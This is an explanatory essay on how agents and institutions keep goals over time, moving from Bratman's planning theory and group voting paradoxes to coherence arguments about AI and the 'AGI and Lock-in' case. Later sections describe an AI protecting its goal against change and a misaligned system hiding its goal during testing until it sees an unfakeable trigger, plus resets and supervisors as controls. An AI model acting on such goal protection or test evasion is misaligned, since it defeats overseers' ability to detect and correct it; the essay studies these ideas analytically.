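The missing ties, according to Bratman, resemble those between people who act together. When two people paint a house together, each intends that the other's intention will help get it done, each fits his plans to the other's, and each would stop if the other did. Someone who follows through on a plan stands in a similar relation to her earlier and later selves. The woman who made the decision at thirty can't respond if she abandons it at forty-five, so the relation isn't a bargain. It is closer to the relation between generations who build a cathedral, where the early builders can influence the later ones but not the reverse.

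Bratman then supposes that a planning agent cares about governing her own life over time, as an end in itself. This supplies the new consideration needed to meet the objection. Someone who resolved in the morning to have one glass of wine at a party, but now thinks several would be better, has a reason to stop at one that is independent of the wine and the hangover. Her decision gives her this reason only because she already cares about governing her own life over time, and if she cares enough, her view of the next glass changes.

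This argument might also support carrying out plans that one has good reason to drop, and Bratman tests it on a puzzle of Gregory Kavka's. A billionaire will pay you a fortune if at midnight you intend to drink a mild poison the following afternoon. The money arrives in the morning, whether or not you go on to drink. By the afternoon, drinking would fit your earlier plan but would only make you ill. Bratman answers that a plan includes how one will look back on it. The guest at the party would not regret having stopped at one glass, but the drinker would regret having drunk the poison, so caring about self-governance supports the guest's resolution and not drinking the poison.

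On this reply, the botanist has a reason to stay with plants if she can't rank plants and moths, but she should switch if moths are clearly better, because her other aims can then outweigh her concern for continuity. The reply protects a long project against wavering and temptation but allows her to give it up for good reasons, which seems about right. The regret test is less reassuring over thirty years than over one evening. A person who has given half her life to a project may approve of it at the end partly because it has shaped what she approves of.

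Tenenbaum (2021), in *On self-governance over time*, accepts that self-governance can support the requirements of rationality at a single moment, but doubts that any notion of self-governance over time can do the same for stability. Ferrero, in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, sees less need for a special end. He argues that an agent who approves of an extended activity as a whole can expect to go on approving of it, so she can do today's part and rely on her own cooperation later. This account fits the happy botanist better than the novelist, who already approves of his novel every morning.

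### Groups whose votes contradict one another

Plans can also coordinate several people. Stanford News (2018) reports Bratman's example of a community garden, in which shared intentions organise the planting and upkeep. But a group can contradict itself even when every member is consistent, a problem central to Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011).

Suppose the woodland trust has three trustees and is thinking of buying a hillside. Let P be the claim that native trees will grow there, and Q the claim that the trust can afford to look after it. All three trustees agree that the trust should buy the hillside if and only if both claims are true.

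| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trustee | yes | yes | yes |
| Second trustee | yes | no | no |
| Third trustee | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each trustee's answers are consistent, the majority's answers contradict one another. By two votes to one in each case, the trust believes that trees will grow, believes that it can afford the upkeep, and denies that both things are true. This is called the discursive dilemma. The city council's circular majorities came from conflicting preferences, whereas the trustees want the same thing and differ only in what they believe.

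Long-lived organisations are especially likely to contradict their own decisions because they seldom vote on connected questions all at once. Trustees might accept one premise in March, after an ecologist's report, and a second in June, when they review the accounts, then refuse in September to buy a hillside that the two premises together imply they should buy. As the record of decisions grows, each new vote can contradict more earlier ones.

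A premise-based procedure restores consistency. The trustees vote only on P and Q, and the trust accepts whatever follows. Here both pass, so the trust buys the hillside, even though two of its three trustees think it shouldn't. The procedure also gives trustees a reason to misreport their views. If the second trustee cares more about stopping the purchase than about answering truthfully, he can vote against P, which then fails by two votes to one. Voting only on the conclusion would respect the majority's view of the purchase, but it would leave the trust with no agreed reasons to apply to the next hillside.

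List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are connected in this way, no voting procedure can handle every combination of consistent opinions, give all members equal weight, settle every proposition by the same rule from the votes on that proposition alone, and still guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements. The premise-based procedure does not treat all propositions equally, since nobody's opinion of the conclusion counts. Letting earlier decisions bind later ones, as precedents do in a court, also ensures consistency, but the outcome then depends on the order in which the questions are decided. If the trustees first reject "P and Q" and then accept P, they are committed to rejecting Q, although two of them believe it.

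So a group can be as consistent as a careful individual, but only if its members sometimes let the group's reasoning or past decisions override what most of them think about the current question. List and Pettit regard this as part of what makes a group an agent in its own right. It also causes ongoing strain, because the overruled majority still has to carry out the decision.

### How a purpose outlives its founders

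A consistent set of decisions is of little use if it disappears when the trustees retire. Organisations prevent this partly by attaching duties to offices rather than people, a feature central to Max Weber's account of bureaucracy. When the trust's warden leaves, the duty to inspect the deer fences every March remains, and somebody has the job of finding a successor. A salary and a list of duties are enough to get the fences inspected, so the trust can continue to pursue its purpose even if the new warden doesn't share the founders' love of the valley.

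The trust's founding deed guides the trustees roughly as a partial plan guides Bratman's traveller. It sets them a problem, how to restore native woodland, and rules out some options, such as selling the valley for holiday homes. It leaves nearly everything else to people who will know more about the valley than the founders did. If changing the deed takes a large majority or a court's consent, the trustees will also reconsider it less often than the planting schedule.

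Cyert and March observed that urgent business crowds out aims that have no deadline. Budgets help to prevent this. If the trust sets aside money each year that it may spend only on planting, somebody has to order saplings before the financial year ends. An endowment also lets the trust plant in years when donors have lost interest. Training passes on what the founders could not write down, such as how to tell a wood that is recovering from one that merely looks green. It works best when a new forester spends some years working beside an old one.

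These mechanisms are stronger together. If the staff have a 10% chance of losing the purpose at each change of leadership, the purpose has a 35% chance of surviving ten changes. Suppose the deed also has a 10% chance of falling out of use each time, the two fail independently, and either can restore the other. The trust then loses its purpose only if both fail at the same change, so the chance of loss at each change falls to 1% and the chance of surviving ten changes rises to 90%. Real failures are seldom this independent, because the people who train the staff also interpret the deed, and a bankruptcy would end both.

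The objection about old decisions is harder to answer here, because the present trustees never made the decision that binds them. Elster had once compared constitutions to Ulysses' ropes, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he conceded that the people who write constitutions are often binding others and not themselves. Bratman's reply from self-governance applies to successors only if they come to share the founders' intention, as a mason might if he joined a half-built cathedral because he wanted to see it finished. Successors who don't share it need other reasons to comply, such as pay, the law, or the promise they made on taking office. Those reasons can last a long time, but they motivate people to follow the deed's wording much more than to care about its purpose.

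This case does not imply that the purpose itself stays fixed. Bratman allows one level of a plan to change while a higher level continues, as when a law student gives up criminal law for tort law but still intends to qualify. He also accepts that people sometimes reject a project outright and begin another. Offices and budgets will serve whatever purpose people give them. If goal displacement turns the woodland trust into a timber business, the same job descriptions and annual accounts will keep that business going.

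Even a loyal organisation has to decide what its purpose means, because a partial plan leaves the details to the people who carry it out. Suppose that drought starts to kill the valley's oaks and that oaks from further south would survive there. The deed specifies "native woodland", and the founders never considered whether southern oaks would count. Trustees could either plant them or refuse, and in both cases claim with some justification to be continuing the founders' work.

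## The case that capable agents are pushed towards coherence

Even without a deed or budget that holds it to a goal, an agent may have a reason to become coherent, because inconsistent choices waste things it wants. A more capable agent would presumably notice the waste sooner and have more ways to stop it. AI safety researchers have drawn large conclusions from this, including that advanced AI systems will pursue fixed goals and resist attempts to change them.

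### Paying to go round in circles

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 for any swap that gives it something it prefers. It starts with A. It pays 1 to swap A for C, another 1 to swap C for B, and another 1 to swap B for A, so it ends up with what it started with and is 3 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent can lose money this way even if nobody is trying to exploit it. For example, the city council with circular majorities pays for new plans after every vote.

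In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson requires a money-pump argument to show that the agent would end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even if it knew in advance what choices it would face. He uses these arguments to show that certain preferences are irrational, while AI safety writers use them to predict that sufficiently advanced AI systems won't have those preferences. The prediction is a different claim, because an agent with an irrational preference may lose no money if it never faces the series of choices that would exploit it.

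The prediction covers much more than circular preferences. In a 2007 paper, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro claimed that any agent that avoids losing resources for nothing must choose as if it were maximising expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility gives every outcome a number, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. Later writers cited a family of "coherence theorems" in support of Omohundro's claim.

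### What the theorems assume

The philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the cited theorems in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and concluded that none of them establishes the claim. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is about preferences between lotteries, meaning gambles over outcomes. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
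- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent's choices can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. The theorem does not show that an agent that violates these axioms will suffer losses or be exploited. Other results do address losses, but they rely on substantial assumptions or reach narrower conclusions.

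| Result | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's theorem | Axioms about preferences, with no probabilities given | The agent maximises expected utility, using probabilities derived from its preferences |
| Dutch book arguments | The agent bets according to its degrees of belief | It is open to a sure loss if its beliefs break the rules of probability; its preferences can be anything |
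| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences | Another policy beats the agent's policy outright unless the agent's policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities |

In a comment on Thornley's article, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah offered a theorem about an agent that has a price for every possible swap. If the agent never loses money overall on a series of swaps that returns it to what it started with, it cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because it would pay to go round that cycle. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cyclic preferences, and that avoiding these falls far short of maximising expected utility.

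### Options that an agent cannot rank

Much of the dispute is about completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. Thornley imagines someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it to the album. If she still has no preference, she has what he calls a preferential gap. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe incomplete preferences as ubiquitous in ordinary life.

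Gaps in an agent's preferences can lead to losses. Suppose the woodland trust can't rank buying a hillside against building a path, but would rather buy the hillside with its deer fence intact than broken. The trust gives up an offer of the hillside with an intact fence for the path, then gives up the path for the same hillside with a broken fence. It had no objection to either swap, but it ends up with something it likes less than what it started with.

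Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The trust has given up the fenced hillside, so it refuses the hillside with the broken fence and keeps the path. This never requires it to act against a preference, because it didn't prefer that hillside to the path. An agent that follows this policy can provably keep the gaps in its preferences and still avoid every money pump that exploits them, if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what swaps are coming, and it can work out its later choices in advance.

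The best answer to Thornley is probably *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, who treat an agent with gaps as a committee whose members each have a veto. In their example, John and David have to share a pizza, and these numbers show how much each likes three of the toppings:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

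John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to have a mushroom pizza and be offered anchovy, or to have an anchovy pizza and be offered pepperoni. If they use their vetoes, they refuse either offer, and the result is worth an average of 1.5 to John and 2 to David. If both agree beforehand to give up their vetoes, the averages rise to 2 and 2.5, because they still end up with anchovy half the time but now get pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half. When one offer is more likely than the other, they can still both gain by making the agreement partly random.

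Wentworth and Lorell infer that an agent with gaps like these in its preferences has an incentive to commit to a complete ranking. They present the argument as intuitive and not fully rigorous. For example, it assumes that John and David expect the same offers, and that they look ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen replies with a formal version of Thornley's policy. The agent compares whole plans, rules out any that are worse than another, and picks freely among the rest. As it acts, it also avoids any continuation that would make its whole plan worse than one it could have followed. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. If it planned before knowing which pizza offer was coming, it would accept both swaps, because that plan is better by both John's numbers and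 David's. It would not have to rank mushroom against anchovy in any other situation.

Petersen also considers whether an agent that follows this rule gradually develops complete preferences. A mule that can't compare hay with water picks one arbitrarily and walks towards it. An observer can soon predict where the mule will end up, but it could have chosen either at the start. A commenter on Petersen's article objects that this only moves the problem to the first moment, since from then on the agent acts as though its preferences were complete.

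The objection matters to Thornley, who wants to use gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. It matters less for long pursuits, because on either account the agent settles on a plan and keeps to it, much as Bratman's planner does. But Thornley's policy requires the agent to remember what it turned down. A trust that had lost its minutes could buy the hillside with the broken fence without knowing that it was violating the policy.

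### From consistency to goals

Shah's main objection applies even if every theorem holds. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, even that of the creature that only twitches, so the theorems alone can't show that an agent will pursue anything recognisable as a goal. Shah thinks there are plausible arguments that an agent will care about outcomes, but they have to be made separately from the theorems. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Fernandez judged the objection technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

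Katja Grace tried to supply a connection in the AI Impacts article that discusses the twitching creature. She thinks coherence can make some behaviour more likely even if it rules none out. An observer may be able to describe an agent's actions as consistent even when the preferences behind them conflict. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The program may have wanted exactly that sequence. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and to keep her money, it is now paying $6 for a membership no better than the $5 one, so it has a reason to change how it weighs those two goals.

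Grace describes three ways this pressure could act. The agent might correct itself, its designers or its training might favour more consistent versions, or consistent rivals might outcompete it. She expects the result to resemble the original agent, but with fewer conflicts between its preferences. For example, a creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing some exact sequence of trades. It would then waste less, so it should pursue red balls more effectively than before.

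Nobody knows how strong the pressure is. As Grace notes, humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the independence axiom. Correcting a preference also has drawbacks, and an agent may find a narrow fix easier. The assistant could ask its user before buying upgrades and leave its conflicting preferences as they are. Grace concedes that it isn't obvious what counts as a preference inside an agent, and that the pressure may not apply to a system that has none. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accordingly limits its claim about the pressure to agents that already have some goal-directedness. Researchers have started to measure whether more capable models are more coherent.

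This seems the most defensible form of the argument. It gives some reason to expect capable agents to waste less because of conflicting preferences, but no basis for estimating how much less or how soon.

### Consistent every year, with different goals

None of this shows that an agent will keep the same goal. Shah notes that the theorem assumes the agent's price for each swap never changes, and Petersen's conditions include stable preferences. The theorems compare choices against one ranking, so they assume that ranking persists.

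An agent can therefore be consistent at every moment while its goal changes. Suppose the trust ranks woodland above meadow and meadow above car parks in one decade, and meadow above woodland and woodland above car parks in the next. Neither ranking contains a cycle. If the trust pays to swap a meadow for woodland in the first decade and pays to swap back in the second, it has paid twice and owns the meadow it began with, even though each swap was an improvement by its ranking at the time.

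Agents that reverse course often do face some pressure to become more coherent. Grace compares an incoherent agent to a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities, each of whom scraps the last one's policies. If every change of direction wastes a year's work, a company that changes direction every three years loses a third of its effort, while one that changes every thirty years loses about 3%. The loss creates pressure only if it falls on someone who can act on it, and a new chief executive may be happy to discard her predecessor's work because she never wanted it.

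Goal displacement is even harder for this kind of pressure to prevent, because the goal usually shifts in one direction. A woodland trust that slowly becomes a timber business never buys back what it sold, so it never completes a cycle of trades. It may even become more consistent as it drifts, because yield per acre is easier to apply to every decision than the health of a wood. Money pumps penalise quick, repeated reversals far more than the slow changes that are the main threat to a goal over several decades.

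### Steering back after every obstacle

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes an argument that bears more directly on persistence. He argues that plans keep running into obstacles, so an agent that succeeds at a long task must notice each obstacle, find a way past it and then return to the same target. If each obstacle sent it after a different target, it would rarely hit the one it started with. Soares calls this tendency to return to the target "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, and makes no claim about feelings or inner states. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if one threw out the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to speak of its goals.

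A little arithmetic supports him. An agent with a 5% chance of losing its target at each obstacle has a 36% chance of still holding it after twenty obstacles, and less than a 1% chance after a hundred. To get past a hundred with even odds, it must keep the chance of loss at each one below about 0.7%. (In preliminary results, *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.95 between a simple test of adaptability and scores on a benchmark of software repairs, though general ability could explain both.)

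The argument only requires the agent to keep its goal until the task ends. Suppose an agent completes 90% of the year-long tasks it starts. Even if every failure came from losing the goal, the agent would have a 10% chance of losing its goal each year, and at that constant rate, about a 4% chance of keeping one for thirty years. The true chance may be much higher, since many failures have other causes, but success on one-year tasks guarantees no more than this. An agent could also hold each goal firmly until the task is done and then drop it, as a good contractor does.

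The wanting does not have to be inside the AI model either. A scaffold could prompt a language model every morning for the best next step towards some target, given yesterday's setbacks. The whole system would steer back towards the target after each obstacle, so by Soares's definition it would want the target. But editing one line of the scaffold could change the target, so the persistence of the system's goal would depend on who can edit that line, much as the persistence of the woodland trust's goal depends on who can change its deed.

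Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that an agent may steer towards a different target from the one its makers trained it on. Early humans behaved as though they wanted to leave as many descendants as possible, but they wanted food, warmth and admiration. The difference became clear when they invented birth control. Similarly, an agent might serve its assigned goal for twenty years because doing so also achieved what it wanted, then abandon that goal when circumstances changed. To an observer this would look like drift, although the agent's own goal had stayed the same.

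A review posted below Soares's article says that much of it is obvious and points out that an agent can want several things. An agent that pursues a distant goal may also want to act with integrity, and it can put integrity first when the two conflict. Such an agent would work around other obstacles to its goal but not around people who try to correct it.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

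In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro gave a reason for a goal to outlast any one task. Suppose an agent loves books, and an arsonist could alter it so that it enjoyed burning them. The agent considers the alteration beforehand, when it still thinks a future full of burnt books would be terrible, so it has reason to prevent the change. Its love of books is enough to give it this reason, so it needn't also value staying the same in the way that Bratman's planner values governing her own life over time.

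This fills the gap left by the money pump argument, because the agent judges the whole future by its current goal. Omohundro allowed exceptions, such as an agent that makes itself vengeful to deter robbers. He also thought such agents would tend to acquire resources. The philosopher David Thorstad is among those who dispute the wider case that AI systems would seek power.

The argument works only if the agent cares about what happens after the change. An agent that discounts the future by 20% a year gives an outcome thirty years away about 0.1% of the weight of the same outcome today, so protecting a goal for that long would be worth little effort. Shah's objection also applies here, because an agent might care about how it acts and not about what results. An agent can also have goals that make it welcome some changes. The botanist who wants to do what is most worthwhile, but suspects she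 may be wrong about what that is, has good reason to leave room for an endorsed revision. Her plant survey is a means to that end, so Omohundro's reasoning doesn't imply that she should defend it.

An agent that wants to protect its goal still has to see a change coming. The arsonist's alteration is sudden and easy to recognise, but the trust moved into timber through small decisions that each seemed to help with planting. A more capable agent might foresee where such steps lead and compare its conduct with a written record of its goal, but it would also be better at finding reasons for the next step. Omohundro's argument establishes that an agent has a motive to guard its goal. Whether the agent succeeds depends on how well it can detect changes in its own standards while using those standards to judge.

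If goal protection does work, it preserves whatever goal the agent has when it becomes able to protect one. The risk of losing that goal would then fall, but any earlier drift would become permanent.

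## The case that AI-run institutions could keep a goal for centuries

An institution run by AI systems could store a program and later restart it in exactly its old state. If the institution suspected that its standards had slipped, it could consult this earlier version, which a person can't do with their younger self. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) builds on this possibility to argue that such an institution could keep almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

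The argument is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make lock-in feasible, given enough investment, not that lock-in is likely to happen. Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions are very likely to persist for an extremely long time. Finnveden and colleagues define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, so the argument doesn't require AI that is cleverer than people.

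### Why earlier regimes changed

Many rulers have wanted their regimes to last forever. Finnveden and colleagues list four main reasons why none has, and argue that each might stop applying.

Foreign intervention can end a regime. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by their example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat. Nobody has ever established one, but Finnveden and colleagues consider this weak evidence that it can't be done, because the technology to run one is fairly recent.

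Rulers also age and die, and their successors often want something else. Caplan thinks this was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AI systems need not age, and an institution could keep spare copies of them. But ending ageing might help less than one would expect, because an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, found that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without it.

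New technology can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such shifts would stop once people had invented every major technology. They might stop sooner if one institution were so far ahead that no invention could help a rival catch up.

Some rebellions succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside. If AI systems that shared the institution's goal did those jobs, they would have no reason to do either. Rebels would then have to defeat the institution by force, and it could build as many loyal systems as it needed to watch them.

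All of these replies except the one about ageing depend at least partly on the institution having no serious rival. For the longest spans, Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance. Even if AI systems ran the woodland trust, it would have no such dominance and would still rely on courts to protect its land. If the legal order had a 0.5% chance each year of collapsing or confiscating the valley, the trust would have only a 22% chance of lasting three centuries, however reliably its AI systems pursued its goal.

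### A founder who can answer questions

The trust's deed did not settle whether oaks from further south count as native woodland. Finnveden and colleagues see the same kind of gap in the Bible, whose writers recorded too little for anyone to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas that later technology created.

They suggest storing the goal in a mind instead. This could be an emulation of a founder's brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI system that had long discussions with the founders about what they wanted and how it would apply to awkward cases. When a new dilemma arose, the institution would start a fresh copy of this mind, tell it the facts and ask for a ruling. Each copy would be new to the job, so its values would not have had time to drift. If the trustees asked it about the oaks, it might remember that the founders loved the sound of the place and the birds, and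 had never cared much where the acorns came from.

A stored mind would preserve far more of a purpose than a deed can. But the founders had no view on many questions, so the stored mind would sometimes have to form an opinion on their behalf, and that opinion might depend on how someone described the situation. Finnveden and colleagues propose starting many copies and giving each a different summary, with the arguments in a different order. The copies could then compare conclusions and advise on how to brief further copies. The researchers expect this to greatly reduce the arbitrariness but not eliminate it.

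### Copies, votes and shared faults

A stored mind is only useful if it remains intact, and this is the part of the argument with the best mathematics behind it. Suppose that each copy of a goal has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any one period. At the end of each period, the institution compares its copies and overwrites any that disagree with the majority. It loses the goal only if most of the copies become corrupted in the same period. With three copies, the chance of this is

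3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%.

Over 1,000 periods, the chance of losing the goal is then 1 − (1 − 0.000298)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. A single copy would almost certainly fail in that time. The last column of the table adds a 0.1% chance per period of a shared fault that corrupts every copy at once.

| Copies | Chance of loss in one period | Chance of loss over 1,000 periods | Same, with the shared fault |
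|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 26% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% | 64% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.03% | 63% |

Without the shared fault, each extra pair of copies makes the loss of the goal roughly thirty times less likely. Finnveden and colleagues point out that computation can be protected in the same way. Several machines do each part of a calculation, and the next part uses the most common answer. The hardware needed to keep errors equally rare grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. For storage, some codes do much better than plain copying.

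The institution does have to repair its copies often. If it waited 100 periods before comparing them, each would have a 63% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least two of the three were corrupt would be 70%, so voting would be worse than relying on a single copy.

When copies share a fault, frequent repairs don't help and extra copies soon stop helping. The chance of avoiding the shared fault for 1,000 periods is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, so the chance of losing the goal can't fall below 63%. To cut that to 10%, the institution would have to make the shared fault about ten times rarer.

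Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation assumes independent errors. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so they would spread the copies around the world. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. They cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. AI systems should be safer than people, since the main danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes is dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared.

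Keeping copies of an AI far apart does not protect them from a flaw they all had from the start, or from an argument that would mislead any of them. The more alike the copies are, the more likely they are to share such a weakness. Redundancy therefore replaces many small, independent risks with a few shared ones, and nobody has measured how large those are.

### Resetting and supervising systems that learn

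Error correction also has a more basic limit, which Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. It ensures that a program runs correctly, but a program that runs correctly can still learn something that changes its goal. An AI manager at the woodland trust might spend forty years learning about soils, donors and timber prices, and end up judging every parcel of land by its yield, even with no errors in its memory.

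Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AI system's values might be too. If so, the manager couldn't keep its goal just by protecting one file from changes as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues therefore ask how an institution could keep its goal even if some of its AI systems drifted, rather than trying to prove that none ever would.

An AI-run institution could limit drift mainly by resetting its systems. For routine jobs, it would regularly return each system to a thoroughly tested state. Some jobs need years of accumulated knowledge, so a version that had changed less would supervise the system doing them. For example, a research system might think about a problem for months, while a copy that had spent much less time on it had to approve each new design. The supervisor might not spot every mistake, but it could block anything catastrophic.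 Where drift was random, many systems with slightly different histories could judge the same case and vote.

An institution that keeps a goal for centuries needs a way to tell drift from learning, and Finnveden and colleagues offer three signs of drift. The system's wishes might contradict something the original version stated clearly. The original version, given an accurate summary of the system's reasoning, might be confident that the system broke a rule the original never wanted broken. Or the system's verdict might depend on something it agrees should be irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments.

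The second sign depends heavily on the summary. If the trust's original AI manager heard only that its successor had stopped planting ash, it would object. To understand the decision, it would need to learn about the disease, the deer and the natural regrowth, and by then it would know much of what the successor knew. It might also have picked up whatever had led the successor astray. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that testers could be corrupted in this way, and suggest that a few unaffected testers could raise the alarm and have everyone reset.

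Resets also erase what a system has learned. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of drifting each month. Without resets, it will almost certainly lose its goal within thirty years. With a reset every year, it would have an altered goal only about 6% of the time, and no alteration would be permanent. But if the job takes three months to learn, the system would still be learning it a quarter of the time. Monthly resets would reduce the time with an altered goal to 0.5%, but the system would never finish learning. It could leave notes for its next version, though these might also pass on the drift.

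Formation Research, a group that studies how to prevent harmful lock-in, accepts the claim about error correction and says nobody has worked explicitly on the subject since. But it proposes regular restarts as a way to break a lock-in, because a restarted system's goals and values would no longer fit the state of the world, and others could act before it regained control. An institution that relied on resets would have to make sure its systems never all restarted at once.

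Finnveden and colleagues say that if some argument reliably changed the mind of every AI system that considered it, a sufficiently cautious institution could refuse to consider it. The institution could train weak AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from the others, and choose a safe but second-best option whenever a decision depended on it. In the extreme, it could forbid philosophy, or halt technological progress so that no new dilemmas arose. They acknowledge that these methods would also prevent changes that many people would welcome, so an institution that used them fully would prevent not only drift but also changes to its goals that it would endorse.

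They regard the preservation of information and the defence of a dominant institution as solid steps in the argument. They are somewhat less certain that the AI systems would have the intended goal and keep it, because they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. Even so, they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all unwanted internal drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating completely. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible, and that the probability should be put at 20% or higher.

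### When a concept no longer fits the world

A goal can also fail because it was based on a view of the world that the institution later learns is wrong. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists. De Blanc imagines an agent that learnt classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The agent's goal no longer refers to anything in its model, even though the agent has lost no data.

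De Blanc proposed a way to translate the goal and tried it on a very small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers the corridor has five places. A computer searches for a map from each new place to the old ones, and a map back, that make the two models' predictions about the results of moves and the agent's observations match as closely as possible. The value of each new place is the average value of the old places it maps to, weighted by probability.

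In the best of ten runs, de Blanc's map matched the new ends to the old ends and split the new middle place almost equally between the two old inner places. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as intended. That case was easy, though, because the agent can see when it is at an end. A harder goal would have been to stand in the third place from the left, which in the old corridor was also the second from the right. In the new corridor these are different places, and the agent cannot tell from its original goal which description mattered. The map gives the second from the right a value of 1 and the third from the left a value of about 0.5.

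The woodland trust could face the same problem. When the founders wrote "native", the trees that had always grown in the valley were also the trees that suited its climate. If the climate warms enough, those will no longer be the same trees. The founders' stored mind could help if they had cared more about one meaning than the other. If they had never distinguished the two, the mind would have to choose between them, just as the trustees would.

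De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and noted that it works only for one class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. He suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, since they somehow manage to do it. Finnveden and colleagues cite his paper and call this kind of drift especially difficult to handle. An institution can reduce the problem by learning less, but it can't count on the climate staying the same.

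### Starting with the right goal

Resets and supervisors use an earlier version of a system as the standard, so they preserve whatever goal the earliest version had. If that version only appeared to share the founders' goal, the institution would preserve the wrong goal. Making an AI system's goals match what its makers intend is the alignment problem, and Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved it.

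They argue that lock-in needs only an easier version of the solution. The systems could be about as capable as people, and people can check the work of such systems more easily than that of much more capable ones. A dominant institution could ban rival AI systems, which would let it use slow, expensive ones and spend years studying how each worked. The systems also wouldn't have to match their makers' intentions perfectly. A system meant to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction would do its job if it stopped every flagrant case, even if it handled some borderline ones differently from how its makers would.

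By Omohundro's reasoning, a system with the wrong goal could have a motive to protect that goal by hiding it. It could behave well whenever it might be in a test and wait for some sign that it wasn't. Its testers would be at least as capable as it was, so they could fake most signs, but not all. For example, the system could wait until it saw the two prime factors of some enormous number, which it could check easily but its testers could not calculate. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising a system whenever it receives such an input, and examining its internal computations for signs of such a plan. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for systems transparent enough to examine in this way could eventually build them.

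They add that if people keep building more capable AI systems without solving alignment, the likely result is rule by AI systems with their own goals rather than a world that carries on as usual. That may be true, but it doesn't support the claim that founders could choose a goal and expect it to last.

### Competitors with other goals

Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, went through a similar list of reasons why societies change and picked out competition as the one that technology seems least likely to remove. He gave three ways competition might end anyway: whoever first automated scientific research might gain a lead worth centuries of progress, the major powers might agree to divide up territory in space, or space settlements might be easier to defend than to attack.

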